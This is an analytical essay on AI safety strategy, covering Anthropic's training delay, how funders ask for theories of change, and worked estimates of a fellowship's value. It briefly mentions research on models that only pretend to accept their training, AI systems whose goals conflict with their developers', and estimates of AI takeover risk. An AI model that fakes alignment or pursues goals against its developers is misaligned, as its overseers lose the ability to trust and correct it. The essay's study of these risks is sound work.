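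This plan is modest but nearly complete. Anthropic controls the step, the plan has dates, it is clear what the company gives up, and "at least" allows a longer delay if the work takes longer. Outsiders still can't easily tell how much the delay set Anthropic back. One commenter wondered whether the company had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent those weeks on later training stages anyway. Another replied that if the delay were a sham, an insider would probably blow the whistle.

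The AI Futures Project added the delay to its model of AI progress. Lifland reports that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, although he thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

Both numbers can be right because they measure different delays. One training run starts six weeks later, but AI systems with dangerous abilities arrive only two to three days later, because their arrival depends on research that Anthropic has not stopped. During the six weeks, its staff can keep improving their methods and running smaller experiments with the models they already have, so a run that starts in January will probably use better methods than one in November would have.

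Suppose, for illustration, that the new model would make Anthropic's research 6 per cent faster. If the model arrives 42 days late, the company loses 6 per cent of 42 days' progress, or about two and a half days. If all the company's researchers had stopped work for those six weeks, it would have lost the full 42 days. If a competitor was going to build the first dangerous system anyway, a delay at Anthropic would not change the date that system was built.

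The same reasoning explains why a shorter wait can have a larger effect. As an experiment, Anthropic has also promised to wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable AI. This wait slows the research itself and recurs with every such model. If the practice continued throughout the period of fastest progress, Lifland estimates that it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the group's model to estimate the delay to superintelligence and got 37 days.

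Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days at first, with an agency that could lengthen it. Gould and Bostock's title gives their result for 60 days. They compare it with Amodei's hope, in September, that pacing might gain "an extra year or two", and 126 days is about a third of one year. When a plan includes numbers, critics can compare it with its purpose in this way. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) more bluntly compares the 14-day promise to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour.

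All of these estimates come from one model, whose makers want a slowdown of many years, and Lifland stresses how uncertain the figures for waiting periods are. The estimates also don't account for the purpose Anthropic gave for the six weeks. A delay that barely affects when dangerous AI arrives could still give engineers enough time to prepare protections for a model before it exists. To judge whether the six weeks were enough, outsiders need to know what standard of security and alignment the company set, and whether it had met it when training began. The evaluators inside the company would be well placed to find out.

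### Planning years ahead, and planning for everyone

Although Dafoe expected plans written many years in advance to fail, he saw value in trying to write them, and quoted Eisenhower's maxim that plans are useless but planning is indispensable. He had learned a great deal from working on the international control of AI. He found these lessons hard to write down, but expected to be able to use them when a particular situation arose.

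The 2024 plan seems to support Dafoe's prediction, since large parts of it failed within two years. But some of the failures were foreseeable, because companies often break voluntary promises that cost them money, and the American election in November was already scheduled. The planners could have set a date by which most companies had to adopt strict policies, and agreed to press for laws instead if they didn't. Dafoe's argument is strong against a detailed blueprint but much weaker against a plan with conditions like these. The AI Futures Project had second thoughts about the order of its steps only a month after it released Plan A, which is a good example of the learning he had in mind.

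His warning also matters less when there is less time. Jurkovic thinks superintelligence may arrive in early 2028, and that avoiding a catastrophe may require a pause or a drastic slowdown within six to twelve months. He proposes three routes for people who don't do technical work: pressing AI companies to act without waiting for governments, lobbying California for a law or an executive order, and lobbying in Washington. The last becomes an option only if, in the next six months, there is an incident roughly ten times as severe as one that involved Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

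Jurkovic adds that most non-technical people in AI safety are following theories of change that are unlikely to produce results in time. A fellowship that needs three years to place its graduates in government could have an excellent theory of change and still be too late. This argument depends heavily on when superintelligence arrives. If it is ten years away, people who dropped slower work on his advice will have given up something valuable.

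Others doubt that the field needs a plan. *A playbook for AI risk reduction focused on misaligned AI* recommends four kinds of work, any of which would improve the odds: alignment research, standards and monitoring, careful AI projects, and information security. It calls working on them "about as much of a 'plan' as we need for the time being". This is sensible advice for someone choosing a career, but it is less useful to a funder who can't afford all four, because a list of helpful measures doesn't set priorities or a standard for when enough has been done.

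In 2026 a co-organiser of an AI safety fellowship in Sydney gave another reason for doing without a central plan: no authority exists to draw one up and divide the tasks. In the organiser's view, a few people should take responsibility for the whole problem, and everyone else should pick one thing they can do well, make it useful for others to build on, and be honest about what they are not covering. A commenter said they didn't understand the plan and posted an assessment by the AI model Claude, which concluded that a person could follow all of this advice and still have no idea what to do about AI risk. The organiser conceded that "meta-plan" was a more precise name, but thought that close inspection shows no clear difference between a plan and a meta-plan.

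The difference is clear enough in practice, because the proposal names no step that someone must take by a given date. But the organiser is right that nobody commands the field, which limits what a concrete plan can cover. Anthropic could postpone its own training run. Supporters of the 2024 plan could decide where to work and what to study, and did, but they could not choose the American government or make other companies keep strict promises. Writers of a strategy for the whole field could at least say which steps they control, whom they have to persuade to take the others, and when they will stop waiting for an answer.

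## What funders ask for and what evaluations measure

Many AI safety projects depend on philanthropic funders. These funders' calls for proposals usually ask applicants for a few sentences on their theory of change or theory of impact. Later, they tend to ask for parts of a concrete plan, such as a budget and a timeline. The published calls don't ask for a theory of victory, and in several of them the funder has already made the argument for how the work would lower the risk of catastrophe.

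### Who explains how the work reduces risk

In 2025 Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient Giving was then called, offered about $40 million over five months for technical safety research. Its *Request for Proposals* (2025) lists 21 research areas. The funder starred eight areas it was especially eager to support and put a dagger on three for which it set a higher bar. Applicants began with a 300-word expression of interest.

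Open Philanthropy supplied the reasons why the research matters. It said that AI systems with roughly human abilities may develop goals that conflict with their developers' and gain enough influence to act on them, and that many of today's safety techniques would probably fail on systems far more capable than people. It warned applicants that "we may ask you to connect your proposal to these motivations", but advised researchers who already had a topic to start with the list of areas. Someone with no opinion about how the transition to advanced AI should go could therefore win a grant to study whether models only pretend to accept their training.

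This division of labour is sensible if the funder understands the strategic question better than the applicants do, but it means that a mistake in the funder's list affects every grant. Open Philanthropy acknowledged that the list favoured areas its evaluators knew and might omit the most important ones. Two of the three topics marked with daggers were conceptual work on the risks from powerful AI and entirely new approaches to superintelligence. Projects on these topics are the most likely to show that something is missing from the list.

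Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* for work on AI governance, which closed in January 2026, lists "theory of change" first among its criteria. Reviewers ask whether a project has "a plausible strategy for reducing" the likelihood or severity of a global catastrophe from AI, and whether that strategy justifies the proposed activities. The second question would be familiar to programme evaluators. The first goes further than most of them would, because applicants must explain how a single programme affects the risk that concerns the whole field.

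In the same call, Coefficient Giving suggests testing a research project by asking whether any of its most plausible findings would have concrete implications for strategy or policy. The test is useful and amounts to a short theory of impact. A study of chip exports would fail it if officials would do the same thing whatever the study found.

Coefficient Giving allows training programmes more latitude. It expects those it supports to have a solid record of relevant work, a compelling case that the programme will help to reduce catastrophic risks, or both. An established organiser could therefore meet that expectation on past work alone, although reviewers also weigh the theory of change.

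Coefficient Giving has a separate programme for what it calls capacity-building, such as courses, conferences, discussion groups and podcasts. Its call, *Funding for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI*, doesn't mention a theory of change. It says the application form covers the applicant, their organisation if they have one, and the activities they want funded. Staff may well ask for more in follow-up questions. But the call already contains the main assumption, that the transition to transformative AI is more likely to go well if more people work on AI risk and know more about it. Earlier capacity-building grants went to BlueDot's courses and to MATS, a research and seminar programme in Berkeley.

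The Cooperative AI Foundation funds research on how AI systems and people can cooperate, and on what happens when they don't. In 2026 it issued a joint call, *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind and others for research on large groups of AI agents that act for different people. The call's "potential impact" criterion is whether a project would "materially advance scientific understanding relevant to this call" or improve people's ability to assess or control the risks. A project can therefore meet the criterion on scientific grounds alone. Applicants don't have to explain why such agents could be dangerous, because the funders do so, citing three papers.

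Applicants have to explain why companies wouldn't solve the problem anyway. This explanation concerns what the grant would change, which Coefficient Giving doesn't list among its criteria for governance work.

The Cooperative AI Foundation's previous call, *Research Grants 2025* (2025), was more demanding about impact. The foundation preferred work with "a clear path to positive impact at a very large scale", such as tools that would let whole populations make decisions together. It admitted that nobody can be sure which research will matter for AI systems that don't exist yet, so its reviewers looked for signs that a project won't carry over, for instance because it depends on a feature of current systems that will probably change. Reviewers can do this without knowing which end state the world will reach.

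The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which recommends grants mainly on behalf of the investor Jaan Tallinn, asked applicants for the longest causal chain in the least space. Its *SFF Charity Funding Rolling Application*, since replaced, gave an organisation one to three sentences under "Plan for impact" to describe its "plan for improving humanity's long term prospects for survival and flourishing" through its actions over the next few years. A longer attachment covered the organisation's history and how its plans fit the fund's mission. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2026) still requires a distinct plan for impact for each project when an organisation submits several.

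The concrete plan is in the rest of the old form, not in the three sentences about humanity's prospects, despite their name. Applicants give a budget, start and end dates, and the probability that they will spend the money as described. They also explain what they would do with half the amount, but the form has no question about what they would do if they got the money and the work failed.

Two funders of smaller projects asked applicants the same question in 2023. *Grant applications and grand narratives* (Elizabeth, 2023) quotes it from the Lightspeed Grants application and reports that the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) used it too. It begins "What impact will [your project] have on the world?" and then asks for the project's goal, how applicants will know whether they have achieved it, and the path to impact. Of all these questions, this one is closest to what an evaluator would want, because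 it asks how applicants will know whether they have succeeded, and their answer could later turn out to be false.

| Call or form | What applicants have to show | Level | Who links the work to lower risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy, technical research | A project, normally in a listed area, and its connection to the funder's motivations if asked | Research agenda | Mostly the funder |
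| Coefficient Giving, AI governance | A plausible strategy for reducing catastrophic risk that justifies the activities | Programme or research agenda | The applicant |
| Coefficient Giving, capacity-building | Who they are and what they would do | Programme | The funder, as far as the call goes |
| Cooperative AI Foundation, 2026 | Scientific progress or better control of risks, and why companies won't provide it | Research agenda | Mostly the funder |
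| Survival and Flourishing Fund, older form | How the organisation improves humanity's long-term prospects | Programme | The applicant |
| Lightspeed Grants and LTFF, 2023, as quoted by Elizabeth | Impact on the world, goal, sign of success and path | Programme or research agenda | The applicant |

### Short forms and grand claims

Coefficient Giving advised applicants to its governance call to spend no more than an hour on the first form. Those invited to continue could expect to spend two to six hours on a full proposal. The first stage focused on the theory of change and the applicant's record and strategic judgement. Risks and costs got more attention later, when a staff member investigated the grant and discussed it with the applicant.

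The argument for this two-stage process is that it saves everyone time. If 1,000 people each spend an hour applying and the funder invites 100 of them to write a four-hour proposal, applicants spend 1,400 hours in total. If all 1,000 had written the full proposal at the outset, they would have spent 4,000 hours, most of them on applications that failed.

Reviewers reject most applicants after reading very little, and Coefficient Giving planned to give no feedback in most cases, so someone whose theory is sound but complicated may never get to explain it. Applicants also have to guess how much explanation the funder wants. When Mousa, a programme officer, announced a call for global health projects, a reader asked how much of the theory of change had to fit into the form's 2,000 characters and how much could wait.

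Elizabeth, who had applied to Lightspeed, the LTFF and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, had trouble with the question about impact itself. She usually wanted money for narrow projects, such as testing whether vegans in the effective altruism movement (which tries to find the most effective ways of doing good) had nutritional deficiencies. Next to a question about impact on the world, such a project looked "small and sad", and she felt an urge to exaggerate. When she applied for funding to review the research on stimulants, she felt the same pressure and added a protocol for people to test the drugs on themselves. She didn't want to develop the protocol, and removed it before submitting.

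She thought the question rewards people who don't mind lying and discourages those who underestimate their own work. It also favours insiders. In one successful application, she simply claimed that the project would improve how people in effective altruism reason. She dared to say so little only because she knew how the judges thought and expected them to ask if they wanted more.

A grantmaker who had worked on the LTFF's form doubted that the problem was common. In their experience, most applicants took the question to be about a project's expected consequences, and few answers sounded grandiose. This is weak evidence about the people Elizabeth was most worried about, because anyone the question put off would not have sent in an answer. The grantmaker accepted that such people might exist, and thought funders could reach those who don't care much about existential risk through narrower calls,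 where the funder already knows what it wants. Open Philanthropy's technical call two years later fits that description quite well.

One of Elizabeth's remedies is for funders to publish a list of intermediate goals, such as making AI safety researchers more productive. Applicants would explain how their project serves one of these goals, and the funder would defend the goal itself. She recognised that people might then pursue a badly worded goal to the letter. She would also keep "grow the movement" off the list, since growth is useful only if someone knows what the new people should do. The capacity-building call partly addresses that concern by naming fields that need people, including information security and the economics of AI.

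Not asking the question at all also has dangers. Another commenter, Seth Herd, had spent most of his research career on US government grants, which didn't require applicants to reason about effects. He thought the result was disastrous, because reviewers funded whatever sounded like good work to people already doing similar work. He preferred that the funder and the applicant share the job of working out the chain. This seems right to me only if the funder tells the applicant which part it has already worked out.

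### Judging people instead of their theories

Some funders give a stated theory limited weight. The AI Risk Mitigation Fund prefers applicants with "a concrete vision" of how their work could help, but its *Our grantmaking process* adds that it will support sufficiently promising projects with a vaguer case for impact. Stuart Buck, a former grantmaker at the philanthropy Arnold Ventures, described a simpler method in reply to Elizabeth. He chose issues that seemed worth addressing, looked for talented people already working on them who mainly lacked money, and expected them to come up with better ideas once funded.

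Dafoe's argument for investing in researchers supports this approach. A record of good work is also harder to fake than a theory of change, which takes little effort to write. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2026) says it practises "hits-based giving", accepting many failures in exchange for a few very large successes, and leaves the choice of grants to its recommenders. The recommenders change from round to round, so an applicant who fails once may do better in a later round.

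But outsiders can't easily check someone's judgement, and a fund loses it when that person leaves. The LTFF relied heavily on people who spent most of their time doing the kind of work it funded. When its managers stepped down in 2026, they closed the fund instead of handing over the name. *Closing the LTFF* explains that the fund's record is "mostly a reflection of particular people's judgement", so a new team under the old name would have had a reputation it hadn't earned. Closing the fund was honest towards donors, but it also suggests that little of a fund's success can pass to its successors unless the managers write down what they expected from each grant and what happened.

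A funder can also decide for itself which projects the world needs. *Some things I noticed while LARPing as a grantmaker* (2026) advises grantmakers to work out what should exist and make it exist, instead of only evaluating the proposals they receive. After closing its governance call, Coefficient Giving shifted staff towards finding and filling gaps it considers critical.

A funder that looks for gaps in this way does much of the work on a theory of victory that applicants would otherwise do. The funder's theory may be better than theirs, but if it stays private, nobody outside can find its mistakes. EA Funds, which has set up the Transformative AI Fund to succeed the LTFF, gives another reason to keep applications open to everyone. It expects many of its best grants to be for projects it would never have thought to request.

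### What funders learn after the grant

Checks after a grant usually cover the early part of the chain. Schmidt Sciences, which manages the joint call with the Cooperative AI Foundation, pays for long projects one year at a time, and each payment depends partly on progress towards the goals in the proposal. Coefficient Giving typically starts with one or two years of funding and considers a renewal, perhaps a larger one, once it has more evidence of success. Such reviews can show that a team did the work and produced results, but they usually happen too soon to show whether anyone made a better decision because of the work.

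The Survival and Flourishing Fund's recommenders use applicants' plans for impact to choose between them. The fund generally doesn't follow what grantees do after a grant, so it has no routine way of finding out which plans worked, although the organisation that pays out the money may require reports.

*Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*, by a former manager of the LTFF, gives a "best guess" that the fund has had a fairly large positive impact. The reasons include the fund's early willingness to fund individuals, its access to opportunities that other funders didn't see, and a number of "great" grants. The first two are reasons to expect good results, while the third is about the results themselves. But a fund that makes hundreds of grants will probably support a few people who go on to do something important even if it chooses carelessly, so it would take a comparison with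 other funders to show that the LTFF chose unusually well.

EA Funds promises more regular evidence, in quarterly reports that include an assessment of impact. These reports will be hard to interpret because it also expects most of its grants to achieve little or nothing and a few to achieve enough to make up for the rest. The LTFF made more than 820 grants totaling just under $35 million, an average of about $43,000 each. At that average, the new fund's initial budget of roughly $1 million would pay for about 23 grants.

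Suppose that one grant in 100 is a great success. The chance that none of the 23 grants is a great success would be 0.99^23, or 79 per cent. If the fund chose twice as well, so that two in 100 were great successes, that chance would still be 63 per cent, so donors could hardly tell the two cases apart. Over 820 grants, the better fund would have about 16 great successes and the other about eight. An evaluator might notice that difference, but the LTFF needed nine years to make that many grants. In the meantime, a quarterly report can show whether the fund answers applicants quickly and whether grantees did what they proposed.

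Training programmes can count their outcomes more easily, because they can ask former participants where they work. One aim of Coefficient Giving's capacity-building programme is to increase the number of careers devoted to AI risk, and an alumni survey measures almost exactly that. But if 60 of 100 graduates reply and 45 of them work in AI safety, the programme can report 75 per cent when the true share could be anything from 45 to 85 per cent, depending on where the other 40 work. Graduates who left the field are probably less likely to reply.

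A programme can again use rejected applicants as a comparison group to estimate how many participants would have entered the field anyway. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows* (2026) reports 240 applications for that year's fellowships. Three years later, the foundation could ask the strongest rejected applicants the same questions as the fellows, at little extra cost, and see how many are studying cooperation between AI systems.

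A survey of this kind measures only the short-term outcome. To measure later ones, an evaluator would have to look at what the graduates did in their jobs. Hits-based funders expect a few grants to produce most of the value. If the same is true of a programme's graduates, studying the average graduate would miss most of the programme's value. The evaluator could instead take the five achievements its staff are proudest of and ask the people involved what would have happened without the programme. For example, if a company adopted a safety test that a graduate designed, the evaluator would need to find out whether the graduate would have designed it without the course, and whether the company has ever held back a model because of the test's result.

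## How mixing the levels can hide a missing step

If a company adopts a graduate's safety test but would never hold back a model because of the result, the fellowship can still report a success. Its staff taught the course, a company hired the graduate, and testers now use the test. The missing step is for the test to change someone's decision, which would happen after everything the fellowship measures.

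Using these terms loosely could make such a gap easier to miss. It is easy to show that people in AI safety mix the terms, but much harder to show that this does harm.

### How people mix the terms

The mildest cases are definitions, such as the high-level "plan" in the Rethink Priorities survey and Maas's "theory of impact or -victory". In course notes on Katzke and Bullock's essay, BlueDot Impact describes a theory of victory as "similar to what we want from a strategy", but wonders whether it is less action-oriented. Readers can tell from context what each one means. The survey's wording may still have affected the answers, since most of the five types of answer described a route and barely mentioned where it led. But people may also find routes easier to describe.

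Readers of the 2022 post on theories of victory stretched the term further. One offered a theory of victory for software developers in the effective altruism movement, which ended with the movement's organisations easily hiring good programmers. Another described plans that ended with AI alignment becoming a large field of theoretical computer science, with many of its members trying to prevent a catastrophe. That growth would be a success for the field, but even a large field could fail to prevent the catastrophe. Despite using the term loosely, the same reader noticed the missing step, pointing out that someone would still have to put the technical solution into practice and that this was hard to work on without a clearer strategy.

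A 2025 proposal for an international AI governance standard is a more serious case. It says there is no shared idea of what success would look like, and offers three goals and nine subgoals that together "can constitute a theory of victory". The three goals are to create safe AI, to make sure that the AI systems in use are safe, and to help society withstand disruption. The proposal's team arrived at the goals and subgoals by reading about 50 sources, listing every measure the sources recommended, and sorting the measures by purpose.

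A list like this shows what experts want governments to do, but not that doing all of it would be enough. The team started by assuming that some set of goals would amount to readiness, then looked for that set in existing recommendations. If every expert had overlooked the same necessary measure, the list would lack it too. The team drew arrows between some of the goals to show which depend on which, and left a fuller map for later. That map would be the most useful part for finding missing steps. Without it, a government that had met eight of the nine subgoals could not tell whether the ninth was minor or the other eight depended on it.

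*Path to Victory*, the Sydney fellowship organiser's "meta-plan", has the most ambitious title. The organiser anticipated some of the criticism, explaining in a footnote that the strategy's name includes the quotation marks and that they are important.

The post also discusses a version of this problem. The organiser worries that without central coordination, the field may neglect something essential. According to one of the AI-written critiques appended to the post, asking people to be open about their gaps is not enough, because people get credit for seeming to have a topic under control, so it can look covered when it is not. The suggested remedies are independent reviews and public criteria for when a topic counts as covered.

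Public health researchers also mix their terms, although they have had longer to settle them. In *Using theory of change to design and evaluate public health interventions*, Breuer, Lee and colleagues (2016) reviewed 62 papers and reports that used the phrase "theory of change". They found that people often treat a theory of change, a logic model and similar tools as interchangeable, and that most descriptions lacked detail. Forty-nine of the 62 described using the theory to evaluate a programme, but only 18 described using it to design one. A trial search that included all the synonyms returned more than 20,000 results from three databases, so the reviewers kept only papers that used the phrase itself and probably missed some relevant ones.

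*Developing and Optimising the Use of Logic Models in Systematic Reviews* reports the same habit among people who combine the results of many studies. Their choice of term depends largely on their discipline. As a result, a reader may mistake a logic model for a theory of change and think its makers have considered what could go wrong between one box in the diagram and the next.

### Four ways to skip a step

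Mixing the terms matters most when it lets people answer an easier question than they were supposed to. This can happen in at least four ways.

Applicants can justify a project with an account of what the whole field needs, without explaining how the project would help. For example, the fellowship's application might begin with a persuasive account of how an international moratorium would need thousands of inspectors, then go straight to the budget for training 40 people to work at AI companies. Even if that account is entirely correct, it is no evidence for this fellowship in particular, because any other course for testers could use it too.

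People can borrow a number in the same way. Jordan Taylor's *Expected impact of a career in AI safety under different opinions* gave the research community a 10 per cent chance of averting disaster in the scenarios where its work plausibly matters, and divided this by the expected number of researchers. A commenter objected that 500 people would probably have much more than half the chance that 1,000 would. Suppose that 500 people have an 8 per cent chance and 1,000 have 10 per cent. The average across all 1,000 is 0.01 percentage points per person, but each of the second 500 adds only 0.004. A newcomer who uses the average as their own impact is therefore counting work that others would have done anyway.

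Outputs can also be mistaken for outcomes. "We strengthened safety testing at leading companies by training 40 testers" sounds like an outcome, but 40 is the number who finished the course, and only six of them are additional testers. LawAI gives the example of American export controls in the 1990s, which restricted the sale of "high-performance computers", initially defined as machines capable of 195 million theoretical operations per second. Ordinary computers soon became that fast, so officials had to update the threshold six times within a decade. They could truthfully have reported that the rules were up to date, even as the rules became less and less effective at keeping computing power from America's adversaries.

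Evaluators can make this mistake harder to notice by drawing the diagram after the programme has run. Kröner, Hassmann and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the implementation of a hospital-internal digital supply chain system*, studied barcode scanners in a German hospital network. They used what they had measured, such as scanner use, staff satisfaction and time saved, as the outputs and outcomes, then worked back to the activities and resources. They disclosed this and called for further research to validate the links. But a diagram made this way can't show that a programme failed to measure whether it achieved its purpose. If the fellowship used this method, the last box in its diagram would be "employers hired 16 fellows", and the chain would look complete.

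A list of possible mechanisms can take the place of a path. The fellowship might say that its graduates could join companies, advise regulators, start testing firms or teach others. Like Nanda's list for interpretability, this is a good way to find possibilities. But all four routes may fail unless someone with power over a release acts on a bad test result, so having four may be little safer than having one. *Path to Victory* mentions Jay Bailey's distinction between a wall, which gets better with every block, and a bridge, which is useful only when it is complete. If the fellowship's routes are like bridges and all lack the same step, adding more of them doesn't help.

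Finally, people can treat the completion of a plan as progress towards the end state. The fellowship could meet every target in its plan by opening on time, filling its 40 places and spending exactly $1.2 million, without necessarily bringing the end state closer. Something similar happened to part of the 2024 plan. According to *Have we already lost?*, the community put a lot of work into tests for dangerous abilities, partly because companies needed the tests to keep their promises to pause. A progress report covering only the tests would have looked excellent even as those promises weakened.

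### Following the six testers further

A calculation with invented numbers shows what such a gap does to the fellowship's value. Suppose the six additional testers have, between them, a 0.05 chance of catching a dangerous model that everyone else would have missed. If they catch one, there is a 0.3 chance that someone acts on the finding, for instance by holding the model back. If someone does, the probability of a successful transition to advanced AI rises by 0.002. The fellowship then raises the probability of success by

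0.05 × 0.3 × 0.002 = 0.00003,

or 3 in 100,000.

Now suppose that no company would ever hold back a valuable model because of a tester's warning. The 0.3 becomes zero, and so does the fellowship's total effect by this route, but its indicators stay the same. It still trains 40 people, employers still hire 16 of them, and each additional hire still costs $200,000. The log of reported faults might also look good, because managers are usually willing to fix a fault when the fix is cheap.

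| Number | Which account supplies it | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 6 additional testers | Theory of change | Hiring records, and a comparison with applicants who narrowly missed a place |
| 0.05 chance of catching a dangerous model | Theory of change, with some guesswork | Tests in which someone plants faults and the new testers look for them |
| 0.3 chance that someone acts | Partly the theory of change, partly a theory of victory | What companies did after earlier warnings, and what the law requires |
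| 0.002 gain in the probability of success | Theory of victory | No direct evidence, only argument and comparison |

The fellowship's staff can estimate the chance of a catch because it depends on the skill of people they trained. They can learn something about the chance of action by asking employers how they handled past findings. But the chance of action also depends on competition between companies and on whether any law lets a regulator block a release, which belong in a theory of victory.

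The gain of 0.002 depends almost completely on it. The figure could come from supposing that a dangerous model has a 1 per cent chance of causing a permanent catastrophe, and that holding the model back prevents the catastrophe in one case out of five. In the other four, a competitor causes it a few months later. Multiplying 0.01 by 0.2 gives 0.002. Someone who expects an international moratorium might put the one in five much higher, because states would stop the competitor as well, while someone who expects an uncontrolled race might put it close to zero. Nobody can tell from the fellowship's records which of them is right.

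There is some reason to doubt the 0.3 too. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, a July 2026 essay by the head of the think tank CeSIA, argues that companies already know of many useful safety measures that they don't apply. It cites ratings by the organisation SaferAI, in which Anthropic scores highest, at 35 per cent. A company that adopted every good practice already in use somewhere in the industry would score 59 per cent. This suggests that companies are slow to adopt even measures that a competitor has shown to be feasible. It is only indirect evidence of what they would do with an alarming test result, and the essay's author acknowledges a stake, because CeSIA does the kind of advocacy the essay recommends.

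The same essay quotes Ryan Greenblatt's tentative estimates of how much the risk of an AI takeover depends on how seriously the world treats it. He put the risk at about 45 per cent if only a few people in each company try to prevent a takeover, and about 7 per cent under a strong international agreement with enforcement and a slowdown. He has since narrowed the gap between the two estimates. If he is even roughly right, the same six testers could be far more useful in one world than in the other, even if the fellowship taught them equally well in both.

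Three chances in 100,000 can look like a bargain when the stakes are high enough. If failure meant the death of all 8 billion people alive, the fellowship would save 240,000 lives on average, for $5 each. The best global health charities need several thousand dollars to save a life. But if the fellowship raised the probability of success by 0.000002 instead of 0.002, it would cost $5,000 per life and lose its advantage. Nobody has evidence that could distinguish between these two probabilities. A funder who gives money because of the $5 figure is therefore relying almost entirely on a guess about the probability, which the applicant may never have written down.

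### The productivity of safety research

Proposals to slow AI development depend on a similar guess. Gan (2026), an economist at Texas A&M University, points out in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* that nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the hazard, meaning the chance per month that people irreversibly lose control of AI, given that they haven't lost it yet. Gan shows how much depends on this missing number.

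In Gan's model, a regulator promises that the monthly hazard will never exceed a ceiling close to 1 per cent. It also promises that no advance in AI will arrive more than 12 months late, so that a foreign rival can't overtake. Without protection, the most capable AI model in the scenario would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so safety research has to halve the danger about 5.8 times (2^5.8 ≈ 57).

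Gan assumes that a company could achieve one halving every 2.9 months by using all its computing power for safety research. The required halvings would then take about 17 months. Development at full speed would take 18 months, and the permitted delay brings that to 30, so there seems to be enough time. But if safety research is only half as productive as Gan assumes, the halvings take more than 34 months, and the regulator has to break at least one promise. The regulator can keep both promises only if the true productivity is at least 57 per cent of the assumed figure. In practice it has to be higher, because the company also needs computing power to develop the model.

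Gan chose the assumed figure to fit the judgements of the forecasters at the AI Futures Project, including their example of a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe at full speed, so it is not a measurement either. Amodei has argued that today's models make safety research much more productive than it was a few years ago. Gan accepts this as a reason for optimism, but does not think it provides a number a regulator can rely on.

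A first-year student at the University of Pennsylvania ran into the same difficulty while choosing a career. *What is the expected value of working on AI safety?* combines estimates of the risk, of how replaceable a new researcher is, and of how much research helps. The student found no measurement of how much research helps, so assumed that each doubling of the field's total effort cuts the risk by 5 per cent. That assumption almost entirely determines whether the estimated effect of the whole field is to lower the risk by 0.03 or by 3 percentage points. The student later noticed that one figure in the post had no clear source, and warned that other numbers were probably wrong too.

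Researchers could measure some of what goes into the missing number, such as how many planted faults a new method finds or how much faster a team works with it. To convert these measurements into hazard, they would need to know how often such faults lead to an irreversible catastrophe, and there have been no such catastrophes to count. Experts can estimate the rate, but their estimate is only as reliable as their theory of how things go wrong.

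### Objections to the calculation

Anyone can make a claim look unlikely by splitting it into enough stages. Five stages with a 90 per cent chance each give 59 per cent overall, and five at 80 per cent give about one in three. The AI safety theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky named this "the multiple stage fallacy". *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* criticises a blogger on these grounds for dividing the argument for an AI catastrophe into five stages and getting a low probability. If the fallacy also applies to the fellowship estimate, the fellowship may be worth much more than 3 in 100,000.

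The multiplication is correct if each number is estimated as though the earlier steps had happened. People often forget to estimate them that way. Suppose the six testers are spread evenly across companies, and three companies in ten would act on a warning. Those companies may also give new testers better access to their models, so that the chance of a catch is 0.12 there and 0.02 elsewhere. The average is still 0.05, but the chance of a catch that someone acts on is now 0.3 × 0.12, or 0.036, instead of 0.015. The fellowship is therefore worth more than twice as much.

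The original estimate can also be too high. The companies that act on warnings may already have excellent test teams, so six more people add little there. If the chance of an additional catch is 0.01 at those companies and about 0.067 at the others, the average is still 0.05, but the chance of a catch that someone acts on falls to 0.003, and the fellowship is worth a fifth of the original estimate. So the objection is a good reason to ask where the graduates will work, but it doesn't show that the total is too low. And if one of the numbers in the chain is zero, the total is zero wherever they work.

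The fellowship might also do good by other routes. A tester who never catches a dangerous model may still help protect one from theft, and Delaney and colleagues found that better cybersecurity at AI developers is desirable under almost all of the nine strategic visions they examined. If that route added 0.00002, the fellowship's total would be 0.00005, and 0.00002 of it would remain even if nobody ever acted on a test result. It is fair to count this value, and the fellowship's staff should do so by describing the route and estimating how much it adds.

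Giving them credit for routes nobody has described would be too generous, because unforeseen effects can be bad as well as good. The same effect can also be good under one vision and less so under another. For example, Delaney and colleagues think a larger American lead over China is less valuable in visions that try to preserve an international balance of power. If better testing helped American companies release models sooner, people with different theories of victory could disagree about whether that counted for or against the fellowship.

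### Vocabulary or incentives

A more basic objection is that people leave out steps because they benefit from it, and would do so whatever terms they used. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* gives an example. About ten civil society organisations, most of which had signed a call for international limits on AI, wrote a joint submission to an international consultation. The final text named no specific risks, because its drafters feared that officials who disagreed about one would dismiss the whole document. CeSIA pushed for two weeks to have the risks named, then declined to sign and sent its own submission.

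These organisations knew what they were leaving out, so clearer definitions would not have helped. The essay also blames what the field rewards. It counts about 3.6 researchers for every advocate in American AI governance, and says that people who prefer research often judge think tanks' work. If so, researchers have little reason to ask who will act on a paper, because their colleagues will admire it even if no one does.

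Incentives are probably the larger cause, but vocabulary affects how easily people can give in to them. When a funder asks only for a theory of change, an applicant can explain the course, the graduates and the jobs, and stop there without writing anything false. If the funder also asks who would act on the graduates' findings, and why that would make success more likely, the applicant has to answer, admit to not knowing, or invent something. An admission would be useful to the funder, who might know the answer or pay someone to look for it. But if the funder rejects everyone who admits to a gap, applicants will soon start inventing answers instead.

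LawAI is similarly modest about what definitions can achieve. Its review suggests that the field may eventually have to commit to some of its terms, but warns that arguing over words seldom solves a problem by itself. As evidence that definitions can change people's conclusions, it cites Murdick and others, who found that the choice of what counts as AI research affects the measures people use to compare countries' progress. But that finding concerns a different term, and measurement more than grants.

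For the strategy terms themselves, the only evidence of harm is texts in which people use the terms interchangeably or leave out a step. None of these texts shows that a funder made a worse grant because of the wording, or that a project with well-separated accounts did more good than one without them. Breuer and colleagues don't show this either, because they studied how authors described their theories, not whether vague descriptions led to worse programmes.

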